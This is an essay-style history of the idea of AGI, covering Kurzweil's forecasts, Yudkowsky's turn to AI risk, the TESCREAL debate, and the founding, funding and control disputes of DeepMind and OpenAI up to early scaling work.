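Ray Kurzweil, who was known for inventing music synthesizers and reading machines for the blind, supported the forecast with a graph. In books published in 1999 and 2005, he plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy, starting with the mechanical calculators of 1900. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but Kurzweil claimed that the trend ran through four earlier technologies as well, and that the doubling time had fallen from three years to about one. He estimated that the brain performs about ten million billion calculations per second. He then extended the curve and predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045.

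This method tolerates large errors. With a doubling every year, computing per dollar grows about a thousandfold in a decade, so if Kurzweil had underestimated the brain's power by a factor of a thousand, his date would slip by only ten years. That helps to explain his confidence. However, the curve tracks only the price of calculation, and the Dartmouth applicants had thought the main obstacle was writing the programs. Kurzweil's answer was that engineers would scan the brain and copy its methods, but progress of that kind was much harder to put on a graph. He staked money on his forecast in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him that by 2029 no machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The stake was $20,000, and the bet was the first on a website run by a foundation that Brand had helped to start.

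Kurzweil's motive was personal rather than commercial. His father died of a heart attack at 57, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes how Kurzweil spent some time after college thinking about how to bring the dead back to life. He told *Rolling Stone* that "a person is a mind file" and that people have no backup.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence rather than forecast it. In 2000 he defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks the singularity would be good and that people ought to help bring it about, a definition that appears in the Religion News Service report *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Also in 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about superintelligence sooner. Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made money from an internet company, funded it.

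Over the next few years he came to think this was a terrible mistake. In essays from 2008, he explained that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He then decided that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. A superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would pursue them very effectively, and humans would be in its way. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its main subject was risk.

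Yudkowsky changed his judgement of the technology, at some personal sacrifice, but his prediction stayed almost the same. He still believed that machines could improve themselves rapidly and that superintelligence would determine the future, but he no longer believed that the result would be good by default. For several years he still wanted a small, careful team to build the first superintelligence before a careless team did.

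### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, a physics graduate student at the University of Maryland. He meant systems that rival or surpass the brain and could replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, and he warned of an arms race. Hardly anyone else adopted the term.

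The term appeared again in about 2002. Ben Goertzel, whose AI start-up Webmind had failed when the internet boom ended, was editing a collection of essays on machines with general intelligence. Its working title was *Real AI*, and he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Some sources credit Gubrud with the term and others credit Legg, while Peter Voss, who wrote a chapter of the book, counts himself as a co-inventor with Legg and Goertzel. Gubrud used the term first, but the people who made it the name of a field apparently didn't know that until he told them.

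Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and the first conference under that name met at the University of Memphis in 2008. The label told readers what most AI research had stopped trying to do. It didn't tell them what would count as success. Legg and his supervisor Marcus Hutter offered an exact definition in 2007, which says that the intelligence of an agent π is

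Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments matter most, but an agent has to do well in very many environments to score highly. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program, so the definition suits people who treat AGI as a theoretical question.

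Some established academics also wanted to return to the goal of human-level AI, without any talk of a singularity. In 2005, Nils Nilsson of Stanford proposed that the field measure its progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This came much closer to setting a target, and the companies that later defined AGI took a similar approach.

### The TESCREAL thesis

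Two critics, the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres, argued in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, that these circles did far more than keep the idea of AGI alive. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, in Goertzel's version, look forward to humans merging with technology. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism, which grew out of their movement, is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

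According to Gebru and Torres, the values behind much of the drive for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and its prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. Torres once belonged to the circles they criticize and now identifies as an "ardent apostate", so the thesis has the advantages and disadvantages of inside knowledge. It makes claims about who belonged to these movements, what they believed, where the beliefs came from and what they caused, and some of these claims are much better supported than others.

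These movements did share members. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians' mailing list to the Singularity Institute to LessWrong. Bostrom wrote for the same list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later supplied longtermists with some of their main arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has protested that he never met a cosmist, but Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, was for a time the Singularity Institute's director of research. The overlap is among a few prolific people, though, and Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that many people working on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

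Brennan, a rationalist writer, also grants that there are shared ideas. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. The objection is that Torres treats shared assumptions as a creed, as if anyone who accepted one of the seven ideologies accepted them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

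James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticize the idea of the bundle from the left. They think it lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets, and they call the thesis a conspiracy theory. In the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they presented their own futurism as an alternative to the "bourgeois" kind. Hughes is a counterexample to the view that the bundle is libertarian, because he has long argued for a social democratic transhumanism. Torres can reply that people in the same movement often disagree. But if the bundle includes people who want to race to build AGI, people who want to stop and people who want a transhumanist welfare state, you can predict little about what someone will do from the fact that they belong to it.

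The claim about eugenics is true of one ancestor, Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He was an outspoken eugenicist. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, covers the link to a "second wave" of eugenics, in which parents would choose genetic improvements, whereas the state had once controlled breeding. There is some evidence that the old prejudices also survived. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' list, Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the message and repudiated it in 2023.

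However, this doesn't show that the whole bundle descends from eugenics. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, also developed much of the statistics that machine-learning researchers use, and few people would call regression a eugenic method. People can hold an idea without sharing the reasons its originators had for it. Showing that eugenic attitudes are especially common among AGI's builders would require comparing them with other engineers, which a list of intellectual ancestors doesn't do.

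In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the ideologies “a central reason” why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to create AGI. This claim has some support, because the beliefs came well before there was money in them and their influence can be traced to particular companies. RNS reports that Altman has said Yudkowsky “got many of us interested in AGI” and was “critical in the decision” to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then regarded OpenAI as a disaster, so the remark is not conclusive evidence. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, whose founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference.

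But McCarthy, Minsky and Simon were pursuing the goal in the 1950s, before the bundle of ideologies existed, and the neural-network researchers whose methods eventually worked mostly came from psychology and computer science departments rather than from the Extropians' mailing list. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told RNS that the thesis is “highly polemical” and leaves out the strands of AI's history that don't fit it. The ideologies also don't explain the sums involved. Microsoft could see the value of a machine that does office work without having a view on colonising galaxies. The claim is strongest for the handful of people who started early, when working on AGI was bad for a career, and is weak for the much larger number who joined after the work became well paid.

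Brennan is less persuasive on Torres's own politics, arguing at length that Torres rejects technological progress and has no workable picture of a good society. That criticism may be fair, but it is irrelevant to why anyone founded OpenAI.

### Readings of AGI as a religion

Torres also calls TESCREAL a secular religion, with immortality, a paradise among the stars and a last judgment. Earlier scholars had made similar comparisons. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers had been trying since the Middle Ages to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and he counted AI among their projects. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both describe a flawed world, a coming transformation and a new life,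 which the religious texts place in purified bodies and Kurzweil and Moravec place in software. Geraci added that such promises bring researchers prestige and funding, and sociologists of expectations make a similar argument without referring to religion.

The resemblance is hard to deny, and it is partly unconscious. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, told Brickell in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion* that people who ask the big questions about AI take comfort in leaving out the religious answers, which they regard as relics of a less rational age. But the resemblance is not evidence for or against a forecast. A sober warning about nuclear war also resembles prophecy, because it describes fire from the sky. Unlike most prophecies, Vinge's and Kurzweil's have dates and stated conditions under which they would fail.

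People inside the industry tend to say that critics take a joke too seriously. Balwit (2026), in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, reports that AI researchers at Bay Area parties talk about "building God" and that nobody she has met means it literally. She is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, so she has met many of them, but she also has a reason to make them sound sensible. Brennan is not bothered by the comparison to religion, and is in favour of religion if the word covers a community that works for a better world.

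*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics, tracing their own talk of millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. It may well be right, but it mostly suggests that nearly any modern idea about the future can be traced to Christian thought if one looks long enough. Critics also compare the movement to religion for different reasons. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, published in a Catholic magazine, Sammons (2026) objects to it as a false religion that imitates Catholicism, whereas secular critics object to its being a religion at all.

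In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026), a professor of religion at Northeastern University, argues that technology leaders' eschatology, meaning their beliefs about how history ends, shapes how they develop AI behind closed doors. This claim matters most in practice. It could be true even if the beliefs weren't religious, so the evidence for it has to come from the leaders' decisions rather than their vocabulary. Yudkowsky's beliefs about the end of history certainly determined how he spent his life, but he reversed his advice when he found a flaw in his own argument, which isn't how a faith is supposed to work.

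### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Hughes and Sennesh had called the TESCREAL thesis a conspiracy theory. Heaven (2025) applied the same label to AGI itself in the MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He called a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything “a dream, unmoored from reality”, and saw parallels with conspiracy thinking in how believers adjust the idea after each failed prediction.

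The label "conspiracy theory" fits badly in one way, because a conspiracy theory normally alleges that powerful people are secretly doing something, while the companies pursuing AGI announce it in their charters. Heaven's case also depends on the dream of AGI having little connection with what machines can do. That was a reasonable claim about the Extropians in 1995, who had no working system to point to, but it is very hard to make about the general-purpose models of 2026. His complaint that the term is flexible is stronger. People could see that Simon's forecasts had failed because he had said what machines would do and by when. "AGI" came into use as a book title, without an agreed test, so anyone who predicts it can still change the meaning as the date approaches.

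## The first companies founded to build AGI, 2010 to 2019

In 2010 three people in London founded DeepMind to build AGI. One of them was Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel several years earlier. In 2015 a group in San Francisco founded OpenAI with the same aim, largely because they were afraid of what DeepMind and its new owner, Google, might do. Both organisations began without a product, and each came to rely on one of the world's richest companies for its computers.

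### DeepMind's founders and their first investors

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had been a chess prodigy in north London, a designer of successful video games and a neuroscientist. He met Legg while both were doing research at University College London. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a family friend who had left Oxford and helped run a telephone helpline for young Muslims. tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes how Hassabis pitched the idea to Suleyman over poker. As a doctoral student, Hassabis had read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius who trains on a space station to save humanity, and felt it was about him.

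Hassabis wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This comes close to the strongest optimism on Danaher's scale, the view that technology alone is enough to make the future good. The founders agreed that AGI was possible and fairly near, but Legg was gloomier about how it would go. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

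DeepMind's founders found their first big investor through the futurists. In Mallaby's account, as the blogger millicosm retells it in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel. Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, decided to back DeepMind although it had nothing to sell. The history site Neuron Makers describes the company as close to unfundable by the usual logic of venture capital. Hassabis was asking investors to accept that intelligence was an engineering problem and that his team could solve it.

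DeepMind is one of the clearest cases of the futurists' beliefs leading to a company, though its investors may not have shared those beliefs. Thiel seems to have been looking for an unusual investment, and the futurists' conference was a good place to find one. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography reports that he was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, but that by late 2012 he would not invest more because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone who expected DeepMind to build a superhuman machine would hardly have minded that the idea was becoming popular.

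### A formula for intelligence

Legg also brought a definition of what the company was trying to build. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent's intelligence as the sum of its rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. An agent's score in any one environment is its total reward there, which is capped at 1.

If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 2^(−3) and 2^(−5), or 1/8 and 1/32.

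| | Score in the 3-bit environment | Score in the 5-bit environment | Weighted total | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.55 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.70 |

Agent A scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 0.119, which beats Agent B's 0.091 even though B has the higher unweighted average. Which agent counts as more intelligent therefore depends on a weighting that Legg and Hutter chose.

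They justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Intelligence tests reward the answer 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

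The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". If another language swapped the two complexities in the example, A's total would fall to about 0.053 and B's would rise to about 0.128. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of reference machine can change rankings. They expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple reference machines, but they had no elegant way to remove it.

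Even so, the measure captures the ability to adapt, which chess victories did not. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, lower than that of a crude program that only records which action brought the most reward after each observation, because the crude program can learn a little in almost any environment.

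A company could not use the measure as a target in its original form, because nobody can calculate it. By 2011 Legg was at DeepMind and working on that problem. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build general intelligence would have no reliable way to measure their progress. They took an engineering approach to this philosophical problem and built a prototype test that ran learning programs in a large sample of randomly generated environments. A high score on such a test would not have impressed many investors.

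### Atari and the Apollo programme

DeepMind's researchers trained a neural network to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, giving it only the pixels on the screen, the score and the available joystick moves. The network estimated how many future points each move would bring, then adjusted those estimates based on the results, over millions of frames of play. The researchers reported results on seven games in a December 2013 paper and on 49 games in *Nature* in 2015. On more than half of the 49, the system reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score.

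Importantly, the researchers used the same design and settings for every game. An Atari game fits Legg and Hutter's framework because it has an agent, an environment and a reward, and a collection of games is a very small sample of environments. The learning method was general, but each game needed a newly trained network, and a network that had mastered one game could not play the others, just as Deep Blue could play only chess. The system also scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

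Hassabis still defends the choice of games. In a June 2026 conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business, he called them "the perfect proving ground for testing out algorithmic ideas" and described AI as "an engineering science". Games were convenient because they run faster than real time, cost almost nothing to repeat, and produce a score. They also have clear rules and goals, so they leave out most of the everyday situations that Dreyfus had in mind when he compared early AI to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon.

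Hassabis often called DeepMind an Apollo programme for AI. The comparison was good for recruiting because it implied that scientists would join a large team with a historic goal, but it greatly overstated how much anyone knew in 2010. NASA's engineers knew where the moon was and had the physics they needed to get there. Their problems were enormous but fairly well defined, and a government paid for the work. Nobody could usefully define the goal Hassabis was pursuing, he had no proof that his approach would reach it, and his investors would eventually want their money back.

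### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind was short of money, and fundraising took up time that Hassabis wanted for research. Google bought the company in January 2014, for $650 million according to tianpan.co.

Hassabis was not keen to sell DeepMind. The *Book review* concludes that he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, but without Thiel's support he might not have raised enough money.

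Yet Facebook offered more money than Google and could presumably have supplied computers too. Hassabis turned it down after talking to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who didn't seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The shortage of money and compute pushed DeepMind towards a rich buyer, but Hassabis's beliefs helped him decide which one. He accepted a lower price to get an owner who took AGI seriously, which suggests that his conviction was real.

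The founders asked for an ethics and safety board to oversee the use of their technology as a condition of the sale. Suleyman pressed Google hardest for it. The board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and the guests included Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed, because the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard. Google never published a list of the board's members, and it had little visible effect on what the company did.

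The founders then spent several years trying to regain some independence from Google. They sought a separate legal structure, similar to a charity's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. DeepMind was in a weak position to bargain because Google owned the computers it used and covered its losses, which were £477 million in 2019 alone.

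### A Manhattan Project with a rival

Many of the emails between OpenAI's founders became public because Musk later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on LessWrong, puts them in order. The emails are unusually good evidence because the writers were making decisions rather than describing them to journalists, but the two sides in the lawsuit chose which ones to release.

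On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

Altman's reasoning is close to Vinge's. Both treat the technology as more or less inevitable, which can lead a person who fears it to conclude that he should build it. Acting on Altman's premise also tends to make it true, because every new laboratory founded on it makes AI harder to stop.

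The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a more alarming comparison than Apollo. It was secret, it made a weapon, and its scientists began because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, though the German effort was far behind. Hassabis was drawn to the same model. According to the *Book review*, he imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to create a safe superintelligence, with all the best developers on one team. A single project might be careful because it has no competition, so the plan fails if a second one starts in California and the two race each other.

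The founders repeatedly expressed their fear of DeepMind in the emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This may have been partly resentment over his failed bid, but he also worried that one company would control the most powerful technology ever built. Altman's first proposals were meant to prevent that. A nonprofit would own the technology, a five-person board would decide how to use it for the good of the world, and no potentially dangerous technology would leave the laboratory without the board's consent.

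Even before OpenAI launched, Musk doubted that it should be a nonprofit, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside. But being a nonprofit had a practical advantage in hiring. Google and Facebook could easily outbid OpenAI for researchers, and a noble purpose was the main thing OpenAI could offer them.

### What the founders took from start-ups

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe, an early Y Combinator success. He and Altman set up the research laboratory much as they would a start-up. They planned to start with seven to ten people, recruited quickly with template offer letters, and gave employees shares in Y Combinator's start-ups because OpenAI, as a nonprofit, had no shares of its own. Altman liked that this reward did not depend on what the researchers built. Musk advised hiring brilliant people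 who had not yet finished their degrees or made a breakthrough.

Engineers had a higher status at OpenAI than in most research groups. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, loved this, according to Mallaby. DeepMind's leaders dismissed OpenAI's work as all brute force. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI didn't encourage staff to write papers, so nobody should judge it by how many it published. He preferred to list "major demonstrations of working systems".

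Brockman's notes on pay from February 2016 are some evidence that people joined OpenAI partly out of belief. Members of the founding team got a salary of $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Even if the stock is valued generously, he probably gave up several hundred thousand dollars a year. Money still mattered. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers and proposed a rise for everyone. OpenAI added $100,000 to each salary the next day. By 2018 Brockman admitted that OpenAI was losing people “pretty much only” over pay.

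Openness, one of OpenAI's best-known ideals, was partly a recruiting tool. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Sutskever replied to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as AI got closer it would make sense to be less open. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". People who joined to do open science might have wanted to know about the plan to become less open. Sutskever did have a safety argument for it, which was that an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware might misuse what OpenAI published.

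### What Dota 2 taught OpenAI

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas. He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers helped but "play a less important role". Seventeen months later he wrote that slow computers might have caused all past failures, and that given enough hardware "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found".

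A video game did a lot to change his mind. In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players fight for control of a map, and professionals compete for millions of dollars. OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version. Its program learned by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so it always had a suitable challenge, and nobody had to write down any strategy. By June 2017 a single experiment used thousands of processor cores, and performance kept rising as the team added more. In August the program beat some of the world's best players at the one-on-one game. Musk wrote that night, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

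Sutskever had already told Musk that he thought the next step required much more hardware. In the past, he said, a big cluster gave a laboratory only a modest advantage, because it was used to run many experiments at once, and a university could still compete with Google. Now engineers could join hundreds of chips together to run one experiment a hundred times larger. He had also noticed that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He attributed this to human psychology, because researchers lose track of what they were doing if an experiment takes longer, and use a bigger model if it takes less time. On this view, the speed of the hardware limits what anyone can discover. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he thought that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

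The evidence for this was suggestive but thin. Sutskever could point to one game and a few results from Google and Facebook. He also listed ideas that were still missing, such as how a system could use what it learned on one task to learn another. His deadlines were even more optimistic than Herbert Simon's. Within three years, he wrote, robotics "should be completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing open theorem, win programming competitions consistently and supply convincing chatbots. He also wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered to fool a neural network, by the end of the following month. AI eventually achieved the goals for theorems, competitions and chatbots, but later than he predicted.

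In April 2019 a larger version of the system, playing the full five-a-side game, beat the reigning world champions. Sutskever's team won mainly by scaling up the same approach, as he had predicted. This makes it harder to separate OpenAI's need for compute from its leaders' beliefs. The company needed thousands of chips only because they believed that larger experiments would lead to AGI. A group that treated general intelligence as an open question could have kept working with far fewer chips.

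### The argument over control

OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment at its launch because Musk thought the $100 million first planned would sound hopeless beside Google's spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. But Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from everyone else, together about a seventh of the amount announced.

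In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but fell out over who would run it. OpenAI (2024) published a timeline of the dispute, with emails, in response to Musk's lawsuit. According to this timeline, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive, and he said on one call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

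Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", including one run by Hassabis. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in a few years influence their decisions, and so hadn't pushed harder on control. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would give no more money until they committed to staying a nonprofit.

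The OpenAI team refused both Musk's offer and the one he made a few months later to bring OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. If compute had been the only consideration, they should have accepted one of them. OpenAI says the Tesla budget would have started at a billion dollars and grown exponentially. After refusing, the team lost its best-known donor when Musk left the board in February 2018. Their argument about dictatorship makes sense only to people who think AGI is really coming, and they made it in private, when it put a great deal of money at risk. They could also have had selfish reasons to avoid working for Musk.

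### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that donors were willing to help, but that there was a "very large appetite for investments". In December Musk warned that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change at 0 per cent.

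In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new kind of company, governed by its nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion. The board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it. *OpenAI Under Fire* notes that critics called the cap on returns a ploy to encourage inflated expectations. Altman later told Musk the arrangement was the only way they could find to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity".

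OpenAI took investors because it needed money for compute, but an ordinary company could have raised that money more simply. The cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control reflected a belief that the company might one day earn enormous sums and hold dangerous power. Founders who expected to sell ordinary software would have had no reason to cap returns at a hundred times the investment. But the cap cost investors nothing in 2019, and OpenAI dropped it in its 2025 reorganisation. The nonprofit's control was a more serious commitment, since it allowed the board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

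Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if it would help to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous, and he wanted no contract, so that OpenAI could leave at any time. By 2019 Musk had left, OpenAI's computing bill was far larger, and it accepted a much closer tie to Microsoft. The deal was somewhat similar to DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, although OpenAI kept its own board and remained a separate company.

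### An inside report and a lawsuit

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office soon after the restructuring. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) describes a yearly vote in which employees guessed when AGI would arrive. Their guesses varied widely, but half the laboratory thought it likely within fifteen years, at a time when many researchers still doubted that AGI was possible. Hao also reported that OpenAI based employees' pay partly on how well they had absorbed its charter, the 2018 document that set out its mission and defined AGI.

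Hao's main finding was that OpenAI's public ideals no longer matched how it worked in private. It had promised openness but had become secretive, and it was competing hard for money and attention. Sutskever had anticipated the secrecy in a 2016 email that was not yet public. Hao's report suggests that sincere belief could reinforce commercial pressure as well as conflict with it. Employees who thought that AGI was coming soon, and that OpenAI had to reach it first to make it safe, had a principled reason to keep secrets and raise money.

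Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He also accused Microsoft of helping. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted $150 billion in damages redirected to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "sour grapes" from a man who had left and then watched the company succeed.

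On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed the charity they started.

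## Scaling laws and the turn from research question to engineering plan, from 2017

In 2017 Ilya Sutskever believed that more hardware would lead to AGI, but he couldn't tell Musk what results a given number of chips would produce. By January 2020 his colleagues at OpenAI had a partial answer, a formula that gave a language model's error for any amount of training compute. Nobody could explain why the formula held. Many researchers were comfortable with that, and one of the most famous had recently defended this attitude in public.

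### Alchemy or engineering

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, for an influential older paper. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Dreyfus had made the same comparison in 1965, but he thought AI was failing. Rahimi's complaint was that neural networks worked, but the people who trained them often couldn't say why.

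Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied almost at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and won't study a complicated one until it has practical importance.

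The examples are a little selective. LeCun also listed radio, which preceded information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves two decades before anyone produced them. A list of inventions that succeeded without a theory also leaves out efforts, including most of alchemy, that failed because they lacked one.

LeCun's other argument was stronger. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked well, because nobody could prove that training them would reach a good answer. They turned instead to methods they could prove things about, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Neural networks turned out to be the most important method, so the preference for theory had delayed the field by a decade.

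In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers see what each part of a system did. He wrote that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. An engineer can also want to know what each part does. In the 1770s John Smeaton greatly improved the steam engine by changing one thing at a time and measuring the result, with no theory of heat to guide him.

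There is some evidence that the field fell short even by Smeaton's standard. In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed conference papers from 2017 on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. They rarely found all the steps needed to conclude that a new method works. Only 32 per cent of the papers gave confidence intervals for their results, and none explained the calculation. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), LeCun described the field's trial and error, confusion and overconfidence as an adolescent phase that many sciences go through.

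### The values stated in influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined what the field rewarded in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities the writers presented as desirable, and identified 59 values.

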